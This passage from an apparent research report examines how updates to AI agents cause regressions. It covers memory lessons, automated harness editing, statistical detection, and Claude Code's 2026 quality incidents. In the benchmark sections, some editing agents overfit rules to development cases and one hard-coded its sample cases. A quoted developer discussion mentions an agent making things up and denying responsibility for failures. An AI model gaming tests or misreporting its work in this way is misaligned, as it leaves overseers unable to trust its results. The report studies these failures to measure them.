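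To find out how memory causes failures, the researchers collected 355 runs in which an agent with memory failed a task that it had solved three times out of three without memory. The runs covered five memory systems, including WikiTrace. A language model compared each failure with a successful run of the same task and looked for the point where the two parted:

| Cause of the failure | Runs |
|---|---|
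| The agent followed a wrong lesson | 70 |
| It misused a valid lesson | 45 |
| It applied a valid lesson to the wrong kind of task | 41 |
| It followed one lesson when the memory held a better one | 28 |
| No link to any lesson | 171 |

Of the failures, 184 (52%) were attributed to the agent following something in its memory. In one case, it followed a lesson that a task was complete once an object lay beside a lit lamp. The log behind the lesson contradicted this, but the agent had only the lesson. Some of the other 48% may be due to ordinary variation between runs, and the whole classification depends on a model's judgement.

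Lee and colleagues then measured regressions relative to the agent without memory. The regression rate was 6.5% when the agent had only the lessons and 4.5% when it could also consult their sources. The agent with sources also solved more of the tasks that it usually failed without memory.

Rerunning the agent without memory gave a "regression" rate of 9.7%, because an agent that usually solves a task sometimes fails it. Both kinds of memory therefore made the agent more consistent overall, even though some lessons misled it. Regression counts need this baseline, because without it the 6.5% would look like damage done by the lessons.

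The benefit was smallest on retail customer-service tasks, where it would matter most to the shop. The agent scored 86.8% without memory, 85.1% with lessons alone and 88.2% with linked sources, and these differences are within the normal variation between trials.

WikiTrace is designed never to change or delete its lessons, even if they conflict. It adds up to three per run. But Lee and colleagues built each memory once, from a fixed set of runs, and left it unchanged during testing. They didn't test whether the links would still protect an agent after hundreds of updates, when it would have many more lessons to compare and sources to read.

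### Why a verified first update isn't enough

The shop might hope to check its first update carefully and then trust the process that produced it. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, prove that this can't work in general. Their proof describes two imaginary agents that face the same four tasks, all equally common:

| | At the start | After the first update | After the second edit |
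|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 of 4 solved | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Agent B | 1 of 4 solved | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Both agents use the same model and start with the same harness. They propose the same first edit, and a perfect evaluator confirms that it lets them solve one more task without breaking anything. They then propose the same second edit. It lets agent A solve a third task, but it changes nothing for agent B, and none of agent B's later proposals change anything either.

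The two agents are identical in every measurable way until someone tries the second edit, so nobody can tell by testing the first update which one will keep improving.

The example is artificial and doesn't show how often real agents get stuck. It also concerns missed improvement rather than damage, because agent B keeps the gain from its first update. The evidence that later updates can undo earlier gains comes from experiments such as the one with GLM 5.2.

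Cai and colleagues also prove that if a team checks every update before adopting it, and each check establishes a minimum gain, those gains add up. The probabilities of error add up too, so to be 95% sure of the total gain after 20 updates, the team would have to be 99.75% sure of each gain. It would also need fresh cases after every adoption, because the new agent fails at different tasks from the old one.

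All of this assumes that users keep asking for the same things. If their requests change, the guarantee shrinks by the share of tasks that would have to be swapped to turn the old mix into the new one. Suppose the shop could show that each of three updates raised its agent's success rate by at least two percentage points, for a total of at least six. If 3% of its ticket mix changed after each update, the guarantee would shrink by nine points. Even though all three updates had passed, the shop could no longer be sure that its current agent handled today's tickets better than the original agent had handled the tickets of its time.

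## How often do updates cause regressions when someone measures them?

Several teams in 2026 used benchmarks to count the kind of regressions that the shop has no way to count, mostly in coding agents. Their results give some idea of how many regressions an owner without an evaluator misses.

### Small net changes, large movements

*TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared four automatic methods of editing a harness. Each method started with the same coding agent and the same 300 logs from 100 software tasks. The researchers then froze the edited harnesses and ran each one three times on each task in DeepSWE v1.1, a benchmark of 113 programming tasks from other software projects. They paired every run with a run of the original agent on the same task, for 339 pairs per method. The original agent succeeded in 73.2% of its runs.

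| Method | Recoveries | Regressions | Net change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 12.7% | 16.8% | −4.1 points |
| Self-Harness | 13.3% | 13.0% | +0.3 points |
| RRSI | 11.5% | 11.2% | +0.3 points |
| TransHarness | 13.0% | 9.7% | +3.2 points |

With Self-Harness, the outcome changed in more than a quarter of the pairs, but the success rate rose by only 0.3 points, or one extra success in 339 runs. It checks its edits for regressions, but only on the tasks it learns from.

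Meta-Harness raised the success rate by 2.0 points on the 100 tasks that supplied the logs but lowered it by 4.1 points on DeepSWE. A team that tested only on those 100 tasks would have adopted a harmful update.

Whether an update helps depends on how good the agent already is. Let p be the success rate before the update, r the share of failures that the update repairs, and q the share of successes that it breaks. The change in the success rate is

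(1 − p)·r − p·q.

The refund rule repaired 30 of 200 failures (15%) and broke 40 of 800 successes (5%), so the success rate fell by one percentage point. With the same r and q, an agent that started at 50% would have gained five points, and one that started at 95% would have lost four. The same kind of edit becomes riskier as an agent improves, because the agent has fewer failures to repair and more successes to break.

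### An unchanged agent also appears to regress

These regression counts include cases that the update did not break, because an agent's results also vary by chance. An unchanged agent with an 80% chance of success on a task will pass and then fail in 16% of paired runs (0.8 × 0.2), and will fail and then pass equally often.

| Chance of success before and after | Apparent regressions | Apparent recoveries | Net change |
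|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, then 80% | 16% | 16% | 0 |
| 50%, then 50% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 80%, then 60% | 32% | 12% | −20 points |
| 80%, then 100% | 0% | 20% | +20 points |

If the agent had an 80% chance of success on each of the shop's 1,000 tickets, running the same agent on them twice would produce about 160 "regressions" and 160 "recoveries" by chance, which would make the 40 wrong refunds hard to find.

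Chance adds equally to both columns on average, so it makes the net change uncertain but doesn't bias it. TransHarness's gain of 3.2 points has a 95% interval of −2.4 to 8.8. The gain was 6.2 points in the first round of runs, 3.5 in the second and zero in the third.

Separating real regressions from chance requires comparing repeated runs of the unchanged agent, as WikiTrace did. Xia and colleagues ran the original agent three times, and it solved 80, 83 and 85 of the 113 tasks, but they don't report how many tasks changed outcome between runs.

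If the original agent had the same 73% chance of passing every task, it would pass one run and fail the next about 20% of the time, which is more than any of the four methods' regression rates. The true figure must be lower, because the agent nearly always passes some tasks and nearly always fails others, but the three totals don't show how much lower. Chance could therefore explain many of the regressions in the first table. It is less likely to explain the whole difference between Meta-Harness's 16.8% and TransHarness's 9.7%, because both were compared with the same runs of the original agent.

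### Scoring the same agent again

An unchanged agent's overall score can also vary widely. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked five coding agents to improve a working agent on each of five benchmarks, and scored the starting agent afresh in each of the 25 attempts. On PinchBench, a set of office and research tasks, the same starting agent scored 21, 28, 56, 61 and 68 out of 100. On BrowseComp, which tests web research, its scores ranged from 4 to 29. A team that scored an agent once before an update and once after it could easily mistake a difference of this size for the effect of the update.

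Across the 25 attempts, the edited agent did better than the starting agent on 175 test cases, worse on 125 and the same on 925. When the researchers tested each attempt separately, only five showed a difference larger than chance would usually produce. Three were gains on BrowseComp and two were losses on other benchmarks. One of the gains is doubtful because the edited agent scored 29, which the starting agent had also reached in another attempt.

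### Eight runs of every task

Repeated runs can show whether an agent's chance of success on a particular task has changed. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied four editing methods to two harnesses on each of two benchmarks, producing 16 edited agents. The benchmarks were τ³-Banking, with 97 customer-service tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2, with 89 command-line tasks. The researchers ran the original and edited agents eight times on every task.

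The average success rate rose for 11 of the 16 agents. But all 16 lost at least two tasks, meaning that they failed all eight runs of a task the original agent had solved at least once. Each also gained at least one task that the original had never solved. One banking agent gained 13 tasks and lost ten, while its success rate rose from 27.4% to 32.6%.

Some of this turnover is chance too. An agent with a 10% chance of success on a task will solve it at least once in eight runs about 57% of the time. Two sets of eight runs by the same agent would therefore show that task as "lost" about a quarter of the time. Some of the overall changes on the banking tasks also differed in direction between the first four runs and the last four.

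The logs help explain some of the larger changes. In one banking task, the original agent filed a dispute with the correct date for when the customer had noticed the problem, and succeeded in seven of eight runs. Two edited agents also filed the dispute but gave the wrong date. One succeeded in three runs and the other in one. In another task, the customer wanted a checking account, a savings account and a transfer of funds. One edited agent opened the checking account and stopped, and successes fell from five to none.

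Edited agents could also improve or regress on the same task by removing or introducing the same flaw. The original agents sometimes submitted a drawing program that relied on a file missing from the test environment. One edited agent learned to submit a self-contained program, and its successes rose from two to six. Another replaced its working program with one that needed the missing file, and its successes fell from six to one.

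The researchers chose these cases because they were among the largest changes in nearly 1,500 comparisons, so chance probably exaggerated some of them. Eight runs are enough to detect a very large drop but not a moderate one. Detecting a fall from 80% to 60% on a single task with reasonable reliability would take about 60 runs of each version.

### Fitting the cases the editor can see

An edit can raise the score on the cases used to write it and still lower the score on others, as happened with Meta-Harness. In the 25 attempts in *AgentSWE*, coding agents could test their edits on 10 to 50 development cases, and the researchers later scored the best version on held-out cases from the same benchmark. The average gain was 13.1 points on the development cases and 1.8 on the held-out cases. In nine of the 25 attempts, the score rose on the development cases but fell on the held-out cases.

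On PinchBench, two coding agents added rules that used keywords in a request to choose a fixed procedure for that kind of task. The procedures covered only the kinds of task in the development cases. One of these edits raised the score by 59.4 points on the development cases and lowered it by 15.1 points on the others.

The same coding agents had to build new agents from a written requirement and two sample cases. In 11 of 50 attempts, the new agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on the samples. Those 11 averaged 9.9 on six held-out cases. One of them had the two sample cases hard-coded.

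#### Why the best score is usually too high

Scores on reused cases can be misleading even if nobody writes rules for them. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *VHarness-SRSI*, studied more than 4,000 edited harnesses for answering questions about videos. They split the measured difference between a new version and the best version so far into four parts:

measured gain = true gain + fit − champion inflation + noise.

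The true gain is the improvement on new questions. Fit is improvement that appears only on the questions used for testing, and noise is chance variation. Champion inflation happens because the best version so far probably scored high partly by luck.

Suppose the shop could score its tickets and tried ten edits, each on 100 tickets, and none had any effect. With a true success rate of 80%, the scores would typically vary by about four points, so the best of the ten would score about 86% on average. The shop would adopt an edit that does nothing and think it had gained six points. If the next edit raised the true success rate to 83%, it would probably score below 86% and look like a regression.

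In one of Lin and colleagues' runs, 50 rounds of editing raised accuracy by 8.5 points on the 450 questions used to choose between versions. On 2,250 new questions, the gain was 5.0 points, so the score used to choose versions overstated the improvement by about 70%.

#### What the editor gets to read

Lin and colleagues then varied how much the editing agent could see. When the agent saw only which answers were right and counts such as the number of tool calls, the gap between accuracy on the reused questions and on new ones averaged 2.0 points. The gap grew to 3.2 points when the agent could also read the questions and logs and see the video frames. Harnesses that people had written without seeing the test questions showed no gap.

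Logs helped Meta-Harness find better edits, but they also contain details that an editor can overfit to. Lin and colleagues propose showing the editor only total scores and general statistics, and testing each kind of change separately before combining them. Compared with their earlier method, this reduced the average gap by 37.9% and raised the average score on new questions by 6.2%.

The shop can't hide the details this way, because a complaint consists of details and the shop has no total scores to show the coding agent instead.

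### Which edits broke less

Xia and colleagues also tested which features of their method kept regressions down. Each TransHarness edit has a trigger, which detects a situation in the agent's run, and guidance on what the agent should check then. For example, one trigger fires when the agent's own tests pass, and the guidance is to look for requirements that the agent hasn't tested.

When the researchers replaced this guidance with a fixed correction, regressions rose from 9.7% to 16.5% of runs and recoveries fell from 13.0% to 8.8%. The success rate was 65.5%, compared with 73.2% for the original agent. For the shop's agent, "Refund any order that arrives late" is a fixed correction, while an edit in the TransHarness style would tell the agent to check the courier's record and the refund policy before deciding about a late order.

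Reviewing the edits first also seemed to help. One draft told the agent to run the existing tests and fix any failures. A reviewing model narrowed this to failures caused by the agent's own change, because a good run had rightly left an unrelated failure alone. The harness with seven reviewed edits reached 76.4%, while a separately built one with 14 unreviewed edits reached 67.3%. The two harnesses contained different edits, so the review may not account for the whole difference.

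The number of tasks that supplied the logs may matter as well:

| Tasks that supplied logs | Recoveries | Regressions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original agent) | – | – | 73.2% |
| 25 | 12.1% | 15.3% | 69.9% |
| 50 | 14.7% | 17.1% | 70.8% |
| 75 | 14.2% | 13.0% | 74.3% |
| 100 | 13.0% | 9.7% | 76.4% |

The harness built from 50 tasks recovered more failures than the one built from 100, but it also caused many more regressions. The differences from the original agent are small enough to be due to chance, and the researchers built the 100-task harness by a slightly different procedure. Still, nothing in the table suggests that edits based on a handful of complaints would be safer than edits based on many logs.

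### Editing without test results

Most of these methods use scores to choose their edits. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) included a condition closer to learning from logs and feedback. A coding agent revised a harness over several rounds using logs from runs with that harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but it was not told whether any run had succeeded. The method was a version of *Agentic Harness Engineering* that could not look for ready-made harnesses elsewhere.

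| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 69.9% | 75.3% | 59.4% | 68.2% |
| Edited harness, one attempt | 71.4% | 69.7% | 61.3% | 67.4% |
| Original harness, best of five attempts as chosen by the model | 74.7% | 79.2% | 62.9% | 72.3% |

The edits helped slightly with two models and hurt with the third, GPT-5.4, for an average loss of 0.8 points. The loss with GPT-5.4 amounts to five of the 89 tasks, averaged over two runs, so it may be partly chance. But in *EVO-HARNESS*, edits based on the model's own judgement also left the agent slightly worse.

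The last row is a fairer baseline for judging an edited harness. Editing uses many extra runs, so the researchers argue that any gain should be compared with the gain from using those runs for more attempts at each task. Here the extra attempts helped all three models and changed nothing permanently, so they could not cause regressions on later tasks. But they require extra runs on every task, and the shop couldn't safely use them for actions such as refunds unless it ran the attempts in a sandbox.

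Test results improved the edits only slightly, raising the average from 67.6% to 69.7% on the tasks used for editing. When the researchers used 45 tasks for editing, ten for choosing a version and 34 for the final test, the original and edited harnesses both averaged 63.2% on the final test.

### Where updates clearly helped

The same researchers found large gains in ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games without instructions, when the agent could revise its memory, skills and tools as it played. The game gave it frequent feedback. With Claude Opus 4.8, this agent averaged 77.5, compared with 43.3 for an agent that had the same number of actions but a fixed harness. It scored higher in 19 of the 25 games and lower in four. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the average was 38.2, compared with 21.1 for the fixed harness. The agents wrote useful tools, including one that compared successive frames of a game.

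These games suit harness editing because the agent starts with a low score and quickly finds out whether a change has helped. The experiment doesn't test for the regressions that worry the shop, though. Each game had its own harness, so an edit for one could not harm another, and the comparison used the best score reached during play, so a later drop in score didn't count.

The evidence for TransHarness is also stronger than its wide interval suggests. Xia and colleagues tested it with three models, two harnesses per model and two benchmarks, and the success rate rose in all 12 combinations, by 1.1 to 7.9 points. Each gain is uncertain, but chance would rarely produce a gain in every combination.

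*Beneath the Surface* presents a method, based on its findings, that takes regressions into account. When two versions have the same score, for example, it builds on the one that has lost fewer of the original agent's successes. The success rate rose by 3.5 to 7.9 points in all four settings, although each edited agent still lost between one and five tasks that the original had solved at least once. The findings came from runs on the same two benchmarks, so the method may do less well elsewhere.

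### How far these rates apply to a deployed agent

The 10% to 17% figures probably overstate how many tickets the shop's own updates would break. They include an unknown amount of chance variation, because they come from hard tasks that the agent often solves on one attempt and fails on another. Chance would rarely change the result for a routine question about opening hours, which the agent nearly always answers correctly. The harnesses in these experiments also included several edits or had gone through several rounds of editing, whereas the shop added one sentence. And Xia and colleagues tested on software projects that hadn't been used to develop the edits, while next month's tickets will probably resemble this month's.

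In another respect the shop is worse off, because it has no scores. Even TransHarness, which chose its edits without new test runs, needed a record of which of its 300 logs had ended in success. The experiment without test results is the closest match to the shop's situation, but it covered one benchmark of command-line tasks, and its editor had no user complaints to learn from.

The balance between recoveries and regressions is more likely to carry over than the rates themselves. The four methods in the first comparison recovered similar shares of runs, between 11.5% and 13.3%, but their regression rates ranged from 9.7% to 16.8% and largely determined which updates helped. If the shop judged those updates by how many old complaints they resolved, they would seem almost equally good, and it might well choose Self-Harness over TransHarness.

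## Why do regressions stay unnoticed after release?

Researchers can count regressions because they run the old and new agents on the same scored tasks. After release, each request normally goes to only one version, and nobody scores most of the results, so the owner has to notice a regression from complaints or a change in an overall figure. That can take weeks, even at a company with far better measurements than the shop's.

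### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become worse. The explanation came on April 23 in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which describes three changes to the harness:

| Change | In force | Evidence before release | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Internal evaluations showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits | Anthropic restored the higher default after users asked for it |
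| Bug that discarded reasoning in sessions once idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | The code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by staff | Anthropic found and fixed the bug |
| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions | Anthropic removed the limits after a broader evaluation showed a 3% drop |

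Anthropic had lowered the default in response to user feedback. After it released the Opus 4.6 model in February, some users reported that the agent thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen. Changing the default effort from high to medium shortened the waits, but users soon complained that the agent felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices explaining how to change the setting, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic's evaluations had shown the loss in intelligence before release, but it misjudged how much users would mind.

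The second change introduced a bug that no evaluation had shown. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so that its reasons for an edit are available on later turns. Anthropic wanted to make sessions cheaper to resume after an hour's break by dropping the old reasoning once, but the bug made the harness drop it again on every later turn. As the agent lost more and more of the record of its reasons, users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Anthropic believes the bug also caused separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast, because the repeated deletions made the system reprocess text it would otherwise have stored.

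A test that starts a new session and finishes within the hour can't trigger this bug. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One, a change to how the agent displayed its reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had the related repositories as context, but Opus 4.6 did not find it.

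The third change was an instruction to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Anthropic released it together with Opus 4.7, which is wordier than its predecessor. During the investigation, the team removed lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect, and used a broader set of evaluations than before. One of these evaluations showed the 3% drop, for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or a margin of error, but a drop with both models is less likely to be chance. As with the GPT-4o update, the tests that the company required before release didn't measure what went wrong.

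### Why the first reports looked like normal variation

Anthropic began looking into user reports in early March, but at first the team found them hard to tell from the usual complaints. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Neither the company's evaluations nor its own use of the product reproduced the problems at first.

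Some Anthropic staff had also been using a different version from the public one. The company has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public build. OpenAI similarly required all employees to use the same setup as outside customers while it investigated complaints about its coding agent, Codex, according to its report *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*.

Anthropic credits users with making the repairs possible, especially those who sent reports through the product's feedback command or posted reproducible examples. Even developers, who can run the code, may notice a failure late if nobody is watching the agent work. A Reddit user quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* said that a drop in quality is obvious in interactive use but can stay hidden in an automated pipeline until three tasks later.

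This team had evaluations, code reviews, large traffic and expert users, and one of its changes still stayed in place for almost five weeks. Most owners whose agents learn from logs and feedback, including the shop, have neither the evaluations nor the traffic.

### An audit of one developer's logs

Some users tried to measure the decline themselves. On April 2, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, filed a public complaint with an analysis of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* names the developer Ben Vanik as her collaborator. The original analysis, which Claude wrote from Vanik's logs, is by benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. These are some of its main figures:

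| | Jan 30 – Feb 12 | Feb 13 – Mar 7 | Mar 8 – Mar 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the agent hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The agent clearly behaved differently on this developer's work, but the timing doesn't fit Anthropic's explanation well. File reads per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before the first of the three changes. InfoQ writes that the symptoms align closely with the three causes, but the logs end on April 1, so they cover only about a week of the reasoning bug and none of the period with length limits.

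An earlier change may be part of the answer. Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code team, replied to the complaint, posting as bcherny, and pointed out that since February 9 the model had used adaptive thinking, which lets it set how long it thinks. In another reply, discussing five transcripts from a user who had kept the effort setting on high, he wrote that the agent had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up. He suspected adaptive thinking, but it isn't among the three causes in Anthropic's later explanation. According to vibecodehq, Laurenzo had found that no combination of effort settings cured the agent's tendency to choose easy fixes.

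Vanik also changed how he worked, going from one to three sessions at a time in February to five to ten or more in March, across ten projects. The agent's requests to the model rose from about 1,500 in February to 119,000 in March. New projects could easily change how much an agent reads before it edits. The comparison period also contains little data. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 1,200 edits before February 13, compared with nearly 15,000 between March 8 and March 23.

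Two of the report's most striking claims are weaker than they look. A script that blocked the agent from stopping early or denying responsibility for a failure was triggered 173 times in the 17 days after March 8, and never before. But Vanik had added each of its trigger phrases after an incident, so the lack of earlier triggers may only mean that the script wasn't in use yet. The report also links the decline to the date when Claude Code began hiding the model's reasoning. Cherny replied that this changed only the display, and that the model still did the hidden reasoning but locally saved logs would not include it.

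A decline in an agent's performance may barely show in a user's tone. Vanik called March "a complete and utter loss", yet positive words in his messages still outnumbered negative ones by three to one after March 8, compared with 4.4 to one before. None of the figures measure whether the finished work was correct.

### How many cases a live comparison needs

Suppose an owner runs an A/B test and scores a random sample of results from each version. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of scored cases needed for each version:

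n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates of the old and new versions. The constant 7.85 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 80% power, which means the test has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm when nothing has changed and an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it is real.

For a fall from 80% to 77%, the sum in brackets is 0.16 + 0.177, or 0.337. Dividing by 0.03² and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 2,900 scored cases per version. Because the difference is squared, detecting a fall half as large would take about four times as many cases.

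If 1% of users give usable feedback, collecting 2,900 scored cases takes about 290,000 conversations per version. At 1,000 tickets a week, the shop would need more than five years to test each version. It would receive ten ratings a week. With a true success rate of 80%, the weekly share of good ratings would often vary between 70% and 90% by chance, so the shop could not detect a three-point fall from a week's ratings.

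Even 290,000 is optimistic, because the ratings would also have to be accurate and come from typical users.

Offline evaluations avoid this shortage of scores. Anthropic found its 3% drop with one, within four days of releasing the length limits.

### When the damage is in a small slice

The reasoning bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A group of cases that share a trait like this is called a slice. If a slice is small, even a severe regression in it barely changes the overall success rate.

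Suppose 2% of the shop's tickets concern gift orders, and an update lowers the agent's success on them from 80% to 40%. The other 98% of tickets are unaffected. The overall success rate falls by 2% of 40 points, or 0.8 points, from 80% to 79.2%. An owner who knows to look at gift orders has a much easier task than one who watches only the total:

| Comparison | Success rates | Scored cases per version | Conversations per version with 1% feedback |
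|---|---|---|---|
| All tickets | 80% and 79.2% | 40,000 | 4 million |
| Gift orders only | 80% and 40% | 20 | 100,000, including 2,000 about gift orders |

The formula is rough for such small samples, so 25 scored gift orders would be safer than 20. An expert could still read that many from each version in a day or so. The shop receives about 20 gift-order tickets a week, so it could detect the regression in gift orders within two weeks of the update. Detecting it in the total would take 40 weeks, even if the shop scored every ticket.

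Searching for an unknown slice takes more scored cases than checking a known one, but still fewer than watching the total. If the shop split its tickets into 50 equal groups and tested each at the 5% level, it would expect two or three false alarms even if nothing had changed. A stricter level of 0.1% per group would prevent most of these. The shop would then need about 43 scored cases per group, or 2,150 in all, for each version. This works only if one of the groups matches the damaged slice. If the shop sorted its tickets by product, for example, the failed gift orders would be spread across every group.

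Sometimes developers can tell from the update which slice to check. Anthropic had meant to change only what happened after an hour's idle time, so the obvious sessions to check were those that had been idle that long. Likewise, after adding its refund rule, the shop could start with tickets about late parcels. A length limit in the system prompt applies to every session, so it doesn't narrow the search.

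A kind of use that is rare overall can be most of what one person does. Anthropic describes idle sessions as a corner case. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a post with the same title as Anthropic's, Willison (2026) counted 11 sessions that he had left open to resume later, after closing dozens more a few days earlier. He estimates that he spends more time in old sessions than in new ones. A user like him could correctly report that the agent had become much worse while most others correctly reported no change.

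### Updates that overlap

When several changes overlap, it is hard to tell which one caused a regression or whether a fix has worked. Anthropic restored the higher reasoning effort on April 7, but the reasoning bug remained until April 10. Someone working in old sessions on April 8 would still have found the agent forgetful, and might have concluded that effort had never been the problem. On April 16, users received a new model and new length limits at the same time. They couldn't separate the two effects, so Anthropic had to remove prompt lines and test the result.

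In a similar case earlier in the year, OpenAI reduced the thinking time of GPT-5.2 in its Standard and Light settings on January 10, after observing that users preferred faster responses (*ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). The same update unintentionally reduced the Extended setting, which is meant for people who want more reasoning. OpenAI reduced Standard again on February 3 and restored Extended the next day, 25 days after the original update. Anyone comparing average answer quality that week would have seen the effects of two opposite changes.

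OpenAI doesn't state in the notes how it discovered the mistake or how much worse the answers became, so the notes are evidence of an unintended change that lasted for weeks, but not of a measured regression. Like Anthropic's lower default, the change began with an attempt to give users the speed they seemed to want.

The owner of an agent may not know that something has changed. Anthropic's three changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit that other developers use to build agents, so those agents could have got worse even if their developers had edited nothing. Providers also retire models. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, existing conversations continued automatically on a newer model. If a provider did this to the shop's agent in the same week as the refund rule, a before-and-after comparison would measure the combined effect of both changes.

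Other changes are too gradual to have a clear date. *Where the goblins came from* describes how OpenAI's models, starting with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins and similar creatures increasingly often in metaphors. No evaluation score fell, and a single goblin in an answer seemed harmless. OpenAI traced the habit partly to rewards it used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality. A more harmful habit could grow just as gradually.

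### Users and tasks change too

A change in what users ask for can hide a regression completely. Suppose two thirds of the shop's tickets are easy, and its agent succeeds at 90% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones, for an overall success rate of 80%. An update then lowers both rates by three points, to 87% and 57%. If a sale that week brings in enough simple questions to raise the share of easy tickets to 77%, the overall rate is still 80%. An A/B test avoids this problem because both versions get the same mix of tickets.

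Users also learn to work around a worse agent. In the discussion below Cherny's reply, one developer wrote that he learned of the lower default effort only after output quality had plunged, and that he lost about a day of work as a result. He then set the effort to its maximum and had no more terrible sessions. His later logs would show no problem even though the default was still causing trouble for others.

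Workarounds can create new problems. Vanik's script forces the agent to continue whenever the agent calls a failure an existing bug, although another developer in the same discussion had seen the agent identify existing bugs correctly. If such a script is still running after the provider repairs the original fault, it can make the agent fix things it should leave alone, and the provider may see that as a new fault.

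*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's early messages implied that users were largely to blame for the problems. Some users left, and several power users said they had cancelled their subscriptions (Fortune, 2026). Vanik stayed, but he stopped running many sessions at once, so his later logs contained less of the work he said the agent was failing at.

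When dissatisfied users leave, the overall figures can improve. If the shop's gift customers get poor service and stop writing in, the agent's success rate rises from 79.2% back to 80% and the complaints stop, although nobody has fixed the problem.

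## Can tests be built from the logs?

An agent's owner might miss regressions after releasing an update, so they could look for them beforehand by turning old requests into tests. The log contains the request, but a test also needs the agent's starting situation and a way to tell whether a new result is right. The owner then has to run the old and new versions of the agent on the tests, and hide some of the tests from whoever writes the update.

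### Choosing the requests

*Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) built a benchmark for coding agents from about 20,000 anonymized logs of real use in June and July 2026, of which 14,603 concerned code. A model labelled each request by task type, technical field, purpose and user role, and a program picked 300 requests whose mix of labels matched that of the full set.

Bug fixing made up nearly the same share of the labelled requests in the selection (13.9%) as of the coding requests that had a task label (13.8%). In three versions of SWE-bench, it made up 67.4%, so an owner who used that benchmark would mostly be testing work that users seldom ask for.

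The researchers then cut the 300 requests to 129. A model voted five times on whether to keep each one, and people reviewed the close calls. They dropped requests for these reasons:

- the log didn't make the task clear
- the task was trivial, or only looked something up
- private files were missing
- the task needed a login or an internal system that they couldn't reproduce
- another request already covered the same task

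These rules suit a benchmark that compares models, but they would remove many of the cases the shop needs. An update can cause a regression only on a case the agent used to handle, so the shop's tests should include plenty of easy tickets. And nearly all of the shop's tickets depend on internal systems such as the order database.

Repeated requests also make it harder to build tests from logs. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) studied a support assistant for people who use the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory. Its 1,229 logged sessions contained 927 different opening questions, and one question appeared 33 times. An agent's owner should keep the repeats to measure how many users an update affects, but count each question once to measure how many kinds of request it affects.

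Complaints are the easiest source of tests, but they record cases that have already failed. To find its 40 wrong refunds, the shop would also have to sample tickets that nobody complained about.

### Restoring the files and systems

To rerun an old request, someone has to restore what the agent could see and change at the start. Shi and colleagues used several agents for this. One copied file contents from the log, another inferred missing parts, and a third downloaded public data. They also had to leave out files that the original agent had created, because those files would reveal part of the answer. If the original agent had installed a software package halfway through, the restored system had to start without it.

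The researchers checked the restored environments by rerunning the logged tool calls in order. A model scored how well each new result matched the old one, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.92 over 132 environments, and 119 scored at least 0.8. In a separate check of the files, people accepted 38 of 46 restored workspaces. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks still lacked essential files after people had checked them.

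A high replay score shows that the restored environment supports what the old agent did, but a changed agent may open a file that the old one never opened. The restoration process can leave files that seem irrelevant as empty placeholders, so the new agent could fail a test because the file's contents are missing.

This problem would be harder for the shop. If the old agent had never opened the courier's record for the parcel with the wrong house number, someone would have to invent its contents for the test, and those contents would determine whether a refund was right.

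### Deciding what counts as success

The shop may already have a field that marks tickets as resolved, but such fields can be unreliable. At Argonne, Jiang and colleagues examined 2,211 support threads and found that 18% of those marked complete had not been resolved. Another 319 threads had been resolved but never marked complete.

Whether an accurate answer passes a test can depend on the convention used to grade it. *Sports Agent* (Chen, Lin et al., 2026) describes a live Alibaba product that answers questions about sports. When a user asked about Stephen Curry's career three-point shooting, the agent gave correct figures for the regular season. The evaluation counted the answer as incomplete because its convention for career questions also required playoff figures. Someone has to settle such conventions before a test can be meaningful, just as the shop has to decide what it owes a customer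 who accepted a replacement.

#### A model as the judge

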